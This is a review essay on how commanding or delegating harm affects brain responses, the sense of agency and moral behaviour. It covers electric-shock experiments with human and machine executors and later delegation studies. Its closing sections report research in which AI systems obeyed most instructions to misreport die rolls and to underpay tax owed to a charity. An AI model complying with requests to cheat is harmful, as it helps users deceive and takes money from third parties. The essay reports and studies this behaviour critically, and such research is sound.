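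Christian Keysers, one of the senior researchers, described the comparison much more confidently in a press release from the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, carried by Medical Xpress, saying that "merely commanding someone to deliver pain reduces how much your brain processes the pain". The weaker responses in the inferior parietal lobule and fusiform gyrus give this some support. But the signature, the measure designed to respond specifically to other people's pain, did not differ clearly between commanders of a human and direct actors.

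The release compares commanders and intermediaries with people who delivered the shock directly and of their own free will, but it omits that this last group took part in a different experiment. Most readers would assume that the researchers had randomly assigned people to the roles or scanned the same people in every role. Either design would justify the word "reduces" much better.

In the release, Emilie Caspar gave the example of Khieu Samphan, a Khmer Rouge leader sentenced to life imprisonment for genocide and crimes against humanity, who claimed that he had not known what was happening. Participants in the scanner could not have claimed this, because they saw the victim's hand a few seconds after each order. A commander who never sees a victim may feel little because she sees no pain to respond to, a possibility that this experiment does not address.

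### The same people in both roles

In 2018, Caspar and colleagues had the same people serve as commanders and direct actors, but they measured the sense of agency, not the brain's response to pain. For their first experiment, they recruited 36 women in groups of three and analysed data from 35. The three women in each group shared a room and took turns as commander, direct actor and victim. In one condition, the commander told the direct actor aloud whether to give a shock, and both earned five cents for each shock. In the other, the direct actor decided and the commander only watched. After each trial, both wrote down their estimate of the time between the direct actor's key press and a tone.

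| Average estimate | When she decided | When the other decided |
|---|---|---|
| Direct actor | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander | 477 ms | 475 ms |

Shorter estimates indicate stronger temporal binding. Direct actors' estimates were 50 milliseconds shorter when they made the decision themselves, but commanders' estimates hardly changed. The Bayes factor for commanders was 0.23, which supports there being no effect. By this measure, commanders had no more sense of agency over shocks they ordered than over shocks they watched someone else choose.

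Commanders in this experiment, however, gave their orders aloud and judged an interval that began with another woman's key press, so their estimates might reflect only that they had not moved. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the commander a keyboard. Her key press displayed an instruction on the direct actor's screen, and she estimated the time from her own press to the tone. She wore headphones, and equipment hid the direct actor's keys, so she could not hear or see the other woman's press.

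In this version, the researchers varied how much control the commander had and analysed data from 31 women. Commanders felt more responsible when they had more control, rating their responsibility at 90 per cent when the direct actor had to obey, 64 per cent when a random process decided which instruction appeared, and 42 per cent when the direct actor could disobey. Temporal binding, measured by their time estimates, did not differ reliably between the three conditions.

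Caspar and colleagues conclude that choosing an outcome gives a person a full sense of agency only if she also controls it with her own hand. The second experiment supports this less strongly than the first. A commander's interval included the direct actor's reaction time, so it was longer and more variable than a direct actor's, and the researchers could not compare the two. Binding might be too weak over such intervals to show any effect of control. The researchers think this unlikely, because other studies have found binding at delays of up to four seconds.

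Commanders may feel less agency over a shock, but they do not say that they are less to blame for it. In the first experiment, the women rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose freely and pressed the button themselves, and at 81.5 per cent when they decided as commanders, not a significant difference. The researchers suspect that commanders answer this way because they know they ought to feel responsible. If the ratings are sincere, though, commanders shift little blame onto an obedient executor, and the responsibility view gives little reason to expect a weaker response from them.

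The women also rated how bad they had felt about giving shocks, on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged 0.51 as direct actors and 0.77 as commanders, and the difference was not significant. They gave these ratings from memory after playing every role, and the ratings varied widely. But each woman rated both roles, and the results don't suggest that ordering a shock felt less bad than delivering one.

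Women who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire lost more of their sense of agency as commanders. In the results, this loss was linked to impulsivity and poor self-control, not callousness, although the researchers attribute it to callousness in their discussion. They tested several traits without a specific prediction, so the finding needs to be repeated in a larger sample.

The two experiments differed on whether participants gave more shocks as commanders or as free direct actors. In the first, the women gave slightly more as commanders, averaging 31.6 in sixty trials against 29.2 as direct actors. In the second, they gave fewer as commanders, 31.3 against 36.3. Caspar and colleagues suggest that direct actors in the second experiment gave more shocks because the victim could not tell whether they or the commander had decided. The researchers thought of this explanation only after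 seeing the results.

Commanding can also strengthen the sense of agency. The abstract of *Sense of Agency during Group Control*, a preprint, describes three experiments in which people made virtual figures clap or streetlamps turn on. Participants reported more agency when more followers responded, and in two of the experiments the increase was steeper with humanlike figures. Nobody was hurt, and participants rated their agency directly instead of estimating time. They may have been judging how much they had made happen, which could increase with each follower even if each event felt less like their own doing.

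*Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, a 2025 scanner study of civilians and officer cadets, also included both commanders and direct actors, with free choices and orders in each role. It too examined the sense of agency, so it does not provide the missing comparison of how the two roles respond to the sight of pain.

### Pressing and watching

An experiment at a science festival in Amsterdam came closer to that comparison by recording EEG from the same people while they pressed a button that hurt someone and while they watched another person press it. For *Pain Processing in a Social Context and the Link with Psychopathic Personality*, van Heck, Driessen and colleagues (2017) tested 60 visitors and analysed data from 55. Each visitor first sat beside a victim who pressed a button to give herself a painful shock. After fifteen trials, the visitor took over the button and shocked the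 victim. The visitor then became the next victim, and a newcomer took the visitor's place.

The P3 was larger when visitors watched the victim press the button than when they pressed it themselves (*p* = 0.010). The researchers had expected the opposite, because pressing the button made visitors more involved and more responsible.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that acting directly strengthens the response to pain, because the P3 in this experiment was a response to a warning signal. The signal was a white circle that appeared three quarters of a second after the press, and the shock followed three quarters of a second later. The researchers measured the P3 between 410 and 460 milliseconds after the circle appeared, before the victim felt the shock. They measured the brain's response to the shock only in the people receiving it.

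van Heck and colleagues suggest that the circle gave more information to someone watching than to someone who had just pressed the button and already knew that a shock was coming. The order of the conditions may also have contributed. Everyone watched first and pressed second, so the circle was newer to visitors when they watched. The researchers kept this order because they thought that having been a victim might change how people responded to another person's pain, but it prevents them from separating the effect of pressing from the effect of repetition.

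They also measured the error-related negativity, a brief negative brain wave just after a button press that grows when people make a mistake or worry about the outcome. It was larger when visitors shocked someone else than when they later shocked themselves, which the researchers interpret as greater conflict about hurting others. A commander in Caspar's scanner also pressed a button knowing that pain would follow, so she might feel the same conflict. Neither experiment compared this wave between people who gave an order and people who delivered the shock.

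## A human executor compared with a machine executor

The responsibility view, unlike the distance view, predicts that a commander will respond more strongly to a victim's pain when a machine carries out her order than when a person does. Caspar and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two conditions in the scanner, but they did find one when they repeated the procedure with EEG in Study 2 of their 2022 paper.

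The machine, called a robot in the paper, could only press the button that lit up, and the human executor always obeyed too. Any difference in the commander's response must therefore come from what she thought or felt about the executors, or from how they looked and moved on her screen.

### Three roles under EEG

The researchers recruited 48 people for Study 2, more than for the scanner study, because they were testing in a very hot month and expected sweat to spoil many recordings. They excluded only three people because of artefacts. They excluded another 15 who, in at least one role, had ordered fewer than five or more than 55 shocks in 60 trials. The paper reports that 30 people remained, but its statistical tests imply 31.

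Each participant completed sixty trials as commander of a human, sixty as commander of a machine and sixty as an intermediary with a human executor. A tone sounded less than a second after the executor's press, together with a shock if the participant had ordered one. The participant kept still for two seconds without blinking, then gave her time estimate by moving a marker along a scale. The experimenter left the room before every condition, so the experimenter's position was the same for every role, unlike in the scanner.

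| | Commander of a human | Commander of a machine | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of shocks in 60 trials | 22.5 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Felt responsibility | 76% | 86% | 56% |
| P3 (microvolts) | 5.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Early LPP (microvolts) | 8.1 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Late LPP (microvolts) | 8.1 | 9.8 | 5.2 |

The difference in P3 between trials with and without a shock was 3.4 microvolts larger when people commanded a machine than when they commanded a human (*d* = 0.49, Bayes factor 4.1).

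The researchers corrected for the three comparisons they made within each wave. Applying the same correction to all nine comparisons also gives a *p* value of 0.033, so the result does not depend on which of these sets is used. The rarity of the shocks cannot easily explain the result either, since commanders ordered almost exactly as many from the machine as from the human.

Pain ratings were not higher where the P3 was larger. Participants rated the shocks at 399 out of 1,000 on average and the trials without a shock at 54, and the gap between the two did not depend on the role (Bayes factor 0.04). In the group's 2020 study, by contrast, direct actors rated shocks as less painful when they were following orders. The effect of the machine may have been too small to show up in ratings, or the P3 may have been larger for a reason other than the pain.

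### How well felt responsibility fits

Participants felt more responsible when they commanded a machine than when they commanded a human (Bayes factor 16), as the responsibility view requires. The comparison with the scanner experiment also fits this view, because felt responsibility there was almost the same with a machine as with a human, and the researchers found no difference in the brain response. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the higher felt responsibility in Study 2 may explain the larger P3.

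The intermediaries' results make this explanation harder to accept. They felt 20 points less responsible than people commanding a human, twice the gap between commanding a human and commanding a machine. Yet their P3 was almost the same as that of people commanding a human (Bayes factor 0.20). If felt responsibility sets the size of the P3, a 20-point gap would be expected to change it, since the P3 clearly differed when the gap was only 10 points.

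Caspar and colleagues propose that both commanders and intermediaries can displace responsibility onto a human executor, so the difference in power between the two roles no longer affects how they process the outcome. If so, commanders and intermediaries should also have given similar responsibility ratings, but their ratings were far apart. The ratings could reflect what people think they ought to feel, as the group suspected of commanders in 2018. That would preserve the explanation for the intermediaries, but it would also weaken the evidence that people felt more responsible with a machine.

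The LPP follows the ratings of felt responsibility better. In both its early and late parts, the averages rise from intermediary to commander of a human to commander of a machine, as the ratings do. However, only intermediaries and commanders of a machine differed reliably (Bayes factors 5.6 and 7.4). These two roles differ in both who decides and who carries out the order, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the machine. Intermediaries also delivered more shocks, which made each shock slightly less unusual.

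A more direct test would check whether the people whose felt responsibility rose most with the machine also had the largest rise in the P3. The paper does not include this analysis, so the machine may have raised responsibility and the P3 separately.

### Other ways a machine could raise the P3

The P3 responds to many things besides pain, including surprise and attention. If a human executor holds the commander's attention longer than a machine does, the commander has less attention left for the victim's hand when the shock arrives. The P3 would then be larger with a machine executor, even if the commander cared just as much about the victim and blamed the same person in both cases.

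Novelty could have the opposite effect. Few people have seen a machine press a button on their orders, so participants may have watched it closely. The machine could instead have made them more alert in general. If that raised the P3 responses with and without a shock by the same proportion, the difference between them would also increase.

Another possible explanation is that a human executor's finger engages the mirror system more than Caspar's device does, leaving a weaker response to the victim's twitch a moment later. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cites brain-imaging research in which regions involved in understanding actions responded about equally to people and to robots, as long as the robots looked and moved like people. Caspar's device did not look or move like a person. The scanner results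 are compatible with this explanation, because the inferior parietal lobule responded less in commanders of a human than in free direct actors, but not detectably less in commanders of a machine.

These explanations are speculative, and none of them involves blame. Recording where commanders looked would help test the attention explanation. Replacing the plain device with a mechanical hand that moved like a human hand would help test the mirror-system explanation.

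Temporal binding did not differ between the roles. With usable time estimates from 28 people, the Bayes factor for an effect of role was 0.04, which is strong evidence against one. However, the intervals they judged included the executor's reaction time. If the device was consistently faster or slower than the person, the real intervals differed, which could have hidden a difference in binding or created one. The evidence against an effect is therefore convincing only if the device and the person took about equally long.

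### The P3 and the late positive potential

Caspar and colleagues also tested which measures went with restraint, by comparing participants who ordered many shocks as commanders with those who ordered few.

| Measure, as commander | Correlation with number of shocks | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Late LPP | −0.56 | 39 |
| Early LPP | −0.43 | 3.9 |
| P3 | None found | 0.38 |
| Felt responsibility | −0.39 | 7.4 |
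| Time estimates (longer means weaker binding) | 0.44 | 3.3 |

People with a larger LPP ordered fewer shocks, but P3 size was not reliably related to the number ordered. Only the P3 clearly differed between the machine and human executors. Commanders did not order fewer shocks from the machine, so if the larger P3 reflects more concern for the victim, that concern had no visible effect on what they chose.

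Restraint could also affect the LPP, rather than the reverse, because shocks are rarer for people who order few of them. The researchers found similar correlations in the first and second halves of the trials, which counts against the explanation that people who gave many shocks had got used to them. This does not rule out an effect of rarity, because a person who orders few shocks sees few in either half. However, the P3 is well known to grow when an event is rare, so rarity should have produced a correlation with the P3 too.

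The correlation with time estimates shows that participants who ordered more shocks tended to have weaker binding when they decided than when they passed on someone else's decision. Each person's score is relative to her own average, so a high score as commander means that her estimates were longer as commander than as intermediary. It does not measure whether her binding was weak compared with other people's.

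The contrast between the waves may be less sharp than it seems, because the gap between commanding a machine and commanding a human shrank gradually, from 3.4 microvolts in the P3 to 2.4 in the early LPP and 1.7 in the late LPP. The Bayes factor for the early LPP was 0.92, which is inconclusive. The data favoured no difference only in the late LPP (0.26), where a difference was harder to detect because responses varied about twice as much among people commanding a human as in the other roles.

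In comments printed with Caspar and colleagues' paper, a reviewer objected that the average waveform has no visible break at the boundaries the researchers chose for the early and late LPP, and recommended treating the LPP as a single component. The reviewer also warned that averaging electrodes from the front to the back of the head can produce spurious results or hide real ones, though several electrodes analyzed separately also showed larger waves after a shock. If the P3 and the early and late LPP are all parts of one response, it makes little sense to say that the machine affected one part and restraint was associated with another.

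### No direct actors under EEG

Study 2 had no direct actors, so it cannot show that commanding a person dulls the response to pain and that a machine restores it. The data fit three possibilities equally well. If direct actors would have averaged 8.5 microvolts, commanding a human reduces the P3 and commanding a machine leaves it intact. If they would have averaged 5, commanding a human makes no difference and commanding a machine raises the P3 above its normal level. If they would have averaged 12, both kinds of command reduce it.

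The scanner experiments cannot supply the missing figure, because a signature score does not convert into microvolts.

### Painful and painless twitches

At a reviewer's suggestion, Caspar and colleagues ran another EEG experiment, Study 3, to control for the victim's twitch. The victim received a shock on every trial, with both hands under the camera. Painful shocks went to the right hand, and painless shocks that still moved the fingers went to the left. A red or green arrow showed the participant which hand to watch.

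The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed data from 20. The P3 and both parts of the LPP were still larger after painful shocks than after painless ones, but the reviewer was not fully satisfied, because the speed and extent of a visible movement can strongly affect waves like the P3. A smaller hand twitch after painless shocks could therefore account for the result. The reviewer asked whether the researchers could measure the movements from the videos, or at least publish examples. The researchers put an example video online, but the paper gives no measurements.

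In Study 3, a machine always carried out the order. Participants chose the shock in some trials and relayed the experimenter's instruction in others. The difference in P3 between painful and painless shocks averaged 4.2 microvolts when they chose and 2.0 when they relayed (Bayes factor 3.5). A mismatch between the twitches cannot easily explain this, because participants saw the same two hands in both roles. The evidence on the LPP was inconclusive.

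Together, the two experiments fill the four possible combinations of role and executor, although no single experiment includes them all.

| P3 (microvolts) | Human executor | Machine executor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | 5.1 (Study 2) | 8.5 (Study 2), 4.2 (Study 3) |
| Intermediary | 5.4 (Study 2) | 2.0 (Study 3) |

Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can always pass on some of the responsibility when the executor is human, so whether they made the decision hardly affects their response. With a machine, they suggest, an intermediary can still blame the experimenter but a commander can blame nobody, so making the decision has a large effect. This pattern is the strongest support for the responsibility view in the EEG data, and that view explains why the same change of role had an effect in Study 3 but none in Study 2.

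But it relies on comparing separate groups of people. The two experiments also use different baselines. Study 2 subtracts trials without any shock, while Study 3 subtracts trials with a painless one, which is probably why the figure for commanding a machine is 8.5 in one and 4.2 in the other. To establish that the executor changes the effect of role, researchers would need to test all four combinations of role and executor in the same participants, and check whether the effect of role differs between human and machine executors.

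The paper does not report how many painful shocks people in Study 3 chose when they were free to decide. In Study 2, commanders ordered about five fewer than intermediaries. If the same happened in Study 3, the rarity of painful shocks alone could have raised commanders' P3. The researchers also asked participants afterwards how sorry and how bad they had felt in each role. These answers are the experiment's most direct evidence on feeling, but the paper does not report them.

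### Why the scanner did not find the same difference

In the fMRI data, the vicarious pain signature hardly differed between commanding a machine and a human (*d* = 0.09, Bayes factor 0.24). This conflicts with the EEG results.

Caspar and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference mainly to the strict threshold used for the brain maps. At a looser threshold, they report, the insula and the anterior cingulate did respond more when people commanded a machine. But a looser threshold also produces more false positives. In a map of 100,000 voxels with no real differences, a threshold of 0.005 would produce about 500 by chance.

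The strict threshold did not apply to the signature comparison, so it cannot explain that result either. With about 23 people, the comparison had roughly a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the P3, if one existed. It did not detect one, which is moderate evidence against such an effect but does not rule it out. The margin of error on the signature difference runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so an effect of 0.49 falls just inside it.

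The researchers also estimated the likely sources of the EEG signal and found the insula and the anterior cingulate among them. They write in the abstract that these areas "mediated" the effect of the machine. The method uses scalp voltages averaged over participants and fitted to a standard head, and the published maps show the 5 per cent of voxels with the highest values. Some voxels will always be in the top 5 per cent, so although the maps are compatible with a stronger response in pain regions, they do not test for one.

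The longer wait for the shock in the scanner, which the researchers suggest may weaken empathy, could matter more. If so, using a machine may make a difference only when harm follows almost at once. The effect would then be less relevant to drones and missiles, which the paper gives as reasons for studying machines, because a missile can take much longer than a second to arrive.

### Machines that seem to choose

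People can hardly blame a button-pressing device for carrying out their orders, but they might blame a machine that appears to make decisions. On the responsibility view, such a machine should be more like a human executor in weakening the commander's response to the victim's pain. Researchers have tested part of this idea in games where nobody gets hurt.

Ciardo and colleagues had participants play a game with Cozmo, a small commercial robot. A balloon on a screen inflated towards a pin, and the player had to tap a cube to stop it before it burst. Players lost up to 60 points for stopping the balloon, and fewer the longer they waited, but they lost between 80 and 100 if it burst. In some blocks, the robot moved away from its own cube and became inactive, so the participant played alone. In others, it stayed active and could stop the balloon itself, in which case the participant lost no points.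 After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 8.

| What else could stop the balloon | Control when playing alone | Control when it could also stop the balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Robot (30 people) | 6.50 | 6.23 |
| Faulty air pump (30 people) | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| Robot or human (26 people) | 6.58 | 6.28 |

The ratings come from trials in which participants stopped the balloon themselves, so there was no doubt about who had acted. They still felt slightly less in control when the robot could have acted instead. A human partner, of whom participants saw only a hand, had a similar effect. An old air pump that sometimes broke down and stopped the balloon by accident had no reliable effect compared with playing "alone" with a new pump that always worked. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when they see the other party as acting intentionally,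 because imagining what it might do interferes with planning their own action.

The comparison with the faulty pump is crucial but less decisive than it looks. The pump's estimated effect was 0.09 points, with a *t* value below 1, so its standard error must have been larger than 0.09 and its 95 per cent confidence interval must have reached at least 0.27. The pump could therefore have had nearly as large an effect as the robot, for which the estimate was 0.29. The researchers also tested the two on different people. Participants' ratings of how humanlike, lively or intelligent Cozmo seemed did not predict how much control they felt, though with 26 people only a strong relation would have been detectable.

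The thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* describes three experiments in which participants believed that their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. They reported less control with any of these partners than without one. The presence of something else that can act may therefore be enough to reduce a person's sense of control, even if it does not seem to have intentions.

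Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, removed the robot's body as well. Their participants played a similar game online, stopping a growing circle before it turned red, either alone or with "Bobby", an artificial partner shown only as a smiling face. After the circle stopped, a tone sounded and the circle changed colour. Participants held down the space bar for as long as they thought had passed between the stop and the tone, then rated their control. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports samples of 123 people in one experiment and 102 in another.

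When Bobby could also stop the circle, participants reported less control but reproduced shorter intervals, which indicates stronger temporal binding. When Bobby could only watch, both measures were the same as when participants played alone. Le and colleagues suggest that the control ratings reflect a conscious judgement about who is responsible, while binding reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. Binding may strengthen when a partner can act because people then need to track which effects are their own.

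Dolan describes the stronger binding as heightened "unconscious brain activity", but the researchers measured only how long people pressed a key. Le and colleagues note a dispute over whether binding measures agency, since it also occurs between causally linked events that nobody intended. They did not test a human partner, so the experiments do not show that people treat Bobby as they would a person. The researchers told participants that Bobby would be sad if nobody stopped the circle, which invited them to think of the program as having feelings.

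In Caspar's Study 2, by contrast, felt responsibility differed between the human and machine executors, but binding did not. Both results suggest that binding and explicit ratings measure different things. The findings about machines are compatible because Caspar compared a machine with a human executor, while Le compared using a machine with acting alone. A commander could feel more responsible with a machine executor than with a human one, yet less in control than if she had acted alone.

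Cozmo and Bobby had a different role from an executor. Either could act first so that the participant didn't have to, whereas Caspar's executors acted only when ordered, so a commander deciding whether to order a shock did not have to consider whether the executor would act before her. If people's sense of control falls because they imagine what a partner might do, an obedient machine should not reduce it, however clever the machine seems, but one that could refuse an order or choose when to carry it out might.

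### Feeling that a machine's act is one's own

A humanlike machine could instead make the commander feel more involved. People sometimes have a sense of agency over another person's action, which researchers call vicarious agency and detect by measuring temporal binding between the action and its effect. Roselli and Ciardo (2022) note in *Intentions with actions* that vicarious agency disappears when the other party is a computer.

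People still feel vicarious agency over the actions of some machines. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) had participants do a timing task with iCub, a humanoid robot, and found vicarious agency over the robot's actions. The effect was larger in people more inclined to see robots as having intentions. In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) recorded participants' EEG. When a robot was presented as intentional, the EEG suggested that participants predicted the sensory effects of its actions about as accurately as those of their own.

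A plain machine may weaken people's sense of agency. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a reaction-time task with another person, a humanoid robot or a servomotor, a bare motor that turns on command. With the servomotor, participants' sense of agency fell sharply, both for their own actions and for their partner's. Study 2 did not find weaker binding when people commanded Caspar's device, although it resembles the servomotor more than the humanoid. But sharing a task is different from giving orders, and a commander who times the interval from her own press may be judging her own action more than the executor's.

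In two experiments in the preprint on group control, the sense of agency also rose more steeply with humanlike figures than with streetlamps, which suggests that commanders may feel more agency over an executor that resembles a person. This conflicts with the simple idea that commanders feel less agency the more a machine seems to have a mind.

A commander of a humanlike machine may feel both that its act is partly her own and that it deserves some of the blame. Her response to the victim's pain should weaken if the blame matters more, as the responsibility view holds, and strengthen if her sense of having caused the shock matters more. The games with Cozmo and Bobby cannot test these predictions, because they had no victim, but a small change to Caspar's procedure might make a test possible. Researchers could keep the same device and button presses, and tell half of the commanders that the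 machine decides for itself whether to carry out each order. All the commanders would see the same thing on the screen, so a difference between the groups in their response to the shocks would have to come from what they believed about the machine.

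## Whether people do more harm when someone or something else acts for them

In both experiments by Caspar and colleagues, commanders ordered about as many shocks from a machine as from a person. In the scanner experiment, the Bayes factor for any effect of role on the number of shocks was 0.06, which is strong evidence against an effect. The similar numbers are puzzling if a weaker response to a victim's pain makes people readier to cause it, because the P3 in the EEG experiment was smaller with a human executor.

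The procedure may have kept the number of shocks similar across conditions. A commander had to choose each shock separately and then watch it. The same people commanded both executors, and someone who had settled on shocking the victim in a third of the trials may have kept to that rate when the executor changed. Economists and psychologists have studied delegation without some of these constraints, mostly with money at stake instead of pain, and they often find that people behave worse when they delegate.

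### Hiring someone to be selfish

In a dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants either make this decision repeatedly themselves or hire someone to make it for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired delegate decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

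In the ordinary game, a person who wants to keep all the money has to decide to give nothing. Someone who hires a delegate only has to pick the one who tends to give least, without ever asking for anything unfair. Delegates who want to be hired again also have a reason to keep the recipient's share small. The selfishness may therefore come partly from delegates competing for work, which they did not do in Caspar's experiments.

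Delegation does not always leave the recipient worse off. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants chose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the delegates did. Perhaps people who are comfortable being selfish in person don't need a delegate. If so, the people who chose to delegate already differed from those who did not, and comparing the two groups can hide an effect of delegation.

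### How people judge indirect harm

A person may also delegate because she expects others to blame her less. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, asked 150 people about a company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. Some read that the company raised the price to $9. Others read that it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. They rated the original company's behavior from 1 to 10, where 10 meant very unethical. The average rating was 6.85 when the company raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights. People who read both versions judged the sale worse. The researchers found the same reversal with stories about toxic land and air pollution.

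Participants might have been lenient because the company could not be sure what the buyer would do. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments in which the price always rose to $9, and varied what the company knew and controlled.

| What the company did | Rating when judged alone (518 people) | Rating when judged with the others (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
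| Sold the rights to a company that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights knowing that the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid another company to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The company in the bottom row is most like a commander with an obedient executor, because it knew what would happen and set the terms. People who read only that version still judged the company more leniently than one that raised the price itself. Among people who saw all four versions, the gap shrank to 0.16 points, which was not significant, but with 43 people the researchers could have missed a small difference.

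Comparison may also help to explain Caspar's shock counts. Each of her participants commanded a person and a machine in turn, which invited them to compare the two and perhaps conclude that a shock does the same harm whichever one delivers it. Assigning each participant only one kind of executor would test this.

Most of Paharia's participants judged a company's conduct rather than their own. In the last experiment, 743 people rated how likely they would be to hire an underpaid cleaner, on a scale from 0 to 10, though none of them actually hired one. Those offered a cleaner at $7 an hour averaged 3.05, and those offered a firm that charged $6.50 averaged 3.61, a difference just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). The firm was also cheaper, so some people may have preferred it for the price.

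### Telling a machine to cheat

AI assistants let many more people act through a delegate. Gratch and Fast (2022), in *The power to harm*, point out that users can tell an assistant how to do a task as well as what to do, and so dictate the values it works by. Users can also leave the method unspecified.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this freedom affects honesty. Their participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

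In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Those using a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules, stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. Others chose one of three sets of training data, in which the reports always matched the rolls, sometimes exceeded them, or were always six. The rest set a broad goal by turning a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five settings in between.

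| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine trained on chosen data | About 50% |
| A machine given a broad goal | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants in the machine conditions could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment. If dishonest people had been especially drawn to the machine, honesty should have been lower when delegating was voluntary.

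The researchers had expected more people to delegate when they could set a goal or choose training data, but about half delegated with every method. Participants apparently did not seek out a vague way to cheat, although many used one when they had it.

The researchers had not expected the drop from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules, because a rule that turns a 2 into a 6 is as plainly dishonest as a false report. The drop may have occurred because participants write the rule once, in advance, whereas people who report their own rolls must lie about each one just after seeing it.

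### What the instruction leaves unsaid

Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" never has to tell the machine to lie. She can tell other people, and herself, that she asked only for a good result. Köbis and colleagues argue that people usually avoid profitable lies partly to keep from seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to profit from a lie without seeing themselves that way.

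Research on indirect speech supports the idea that people do more harm when someone or something else acts for them. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) cite evidence that people do wrong more readily when something obscures what they are doing, such as when they can steal tokens worth $10 instead of cash. They also cite evidence that hinting at a request instead of stating it makes a speaker less accountable to others.

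Some participants may have misunderstood the machine. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of data, the most common answers were correct, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the results with training data. It is harder to rule out for the dial. Changing the dial's labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, but participants might still have thought that maximizing profit was a legitimate goal that the machine would pursue honestly.

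In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for a human delegate and for an AI system. By their own account, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules and far below the share with the dial. People could make their written instructions as vague as they liked, so the chance to be vague does not by itself lead to as much cheating as the dial did. The dial may have encouraged cheating by offering profit as a ready-made option.

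Independent readers thought that 40 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating. Much of their disagreement with the writers was about partial cheating, which readers saw in 25 per cent of instructions and writers in 10 per cent. This would be expected if some writers hinted at cheating without admitting it, even when labelling their own instructions. One writer, quoted in Scientific American, told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

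The commanders in Caspar's research had no such excuse, because their choice was closer to writing an explicit rule than to setting a goal. On this account, the machine should make less difference to their behaviour.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, a researcher on the die-roll study, compares delegating to a machine to "having a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability". But the experiments with rules, data and dials had no human delegates to compare with the machines. The written-instruction experiment did, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to (*p* = 0.12). The buffer may come from having any delegate, or from the form of the instruction.

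### Delegates who can refuse

The amount of harm also depends on whether the delegate follows instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to AI systems and to 975 people, whom they paid to comply. Both nearly always complied when told to report honestly. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the people refused, but most of the AI systems complied. The AI systems were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

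Across this task and a later one about taxes, human delegates carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. The AI systems carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. The researchers also swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, without telling either kind of delegate. The gap remained, so it did not come from differences in how participants worded their instructions to people and machines.

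So machines can increase wrongdoing even if people ask them for no more of it than they ask of other people. Out of 100 requests for full cheating, people would carry out at most about 40, and these AI systems would carry out between 60 and 95. Caspar's experiment ruled out this difference by using human executors who obeyed orders. If they had been ordinary volunteers, some might have refused, and the victim would then have received fewer shocks from people than from the machine for the same number of orders.

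Warnings reduced the AI systems' compliance but usually did not end it. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced compliance more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity.

People can also get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest delegate, as in Hamman's experiments. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how human and machine delegates had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest delegates of both kinds but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

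### When someone else bears the cost

In the die-roll task, cheating takes money only from whoever funds the research. Köbis and colleagues' tax task has a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their earnings and pay a 35 per cent tax that went to the charity. They strongly supported the charity, rating it 5.7 out of 7 on average.

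People who instructed a human delegate intended to declare 85.0 per cent of their income, compared with 82.9 per cent for people who instructed a machine. The difference was reliable (*p* = 0.001) but small, and the Red Cross would receive about 74 cents less for every $100 earned. Readers who judged the instructions saw no difference between those for humans and those for machines. Participants also could not see a person bear the loss, because it fell on a charity.

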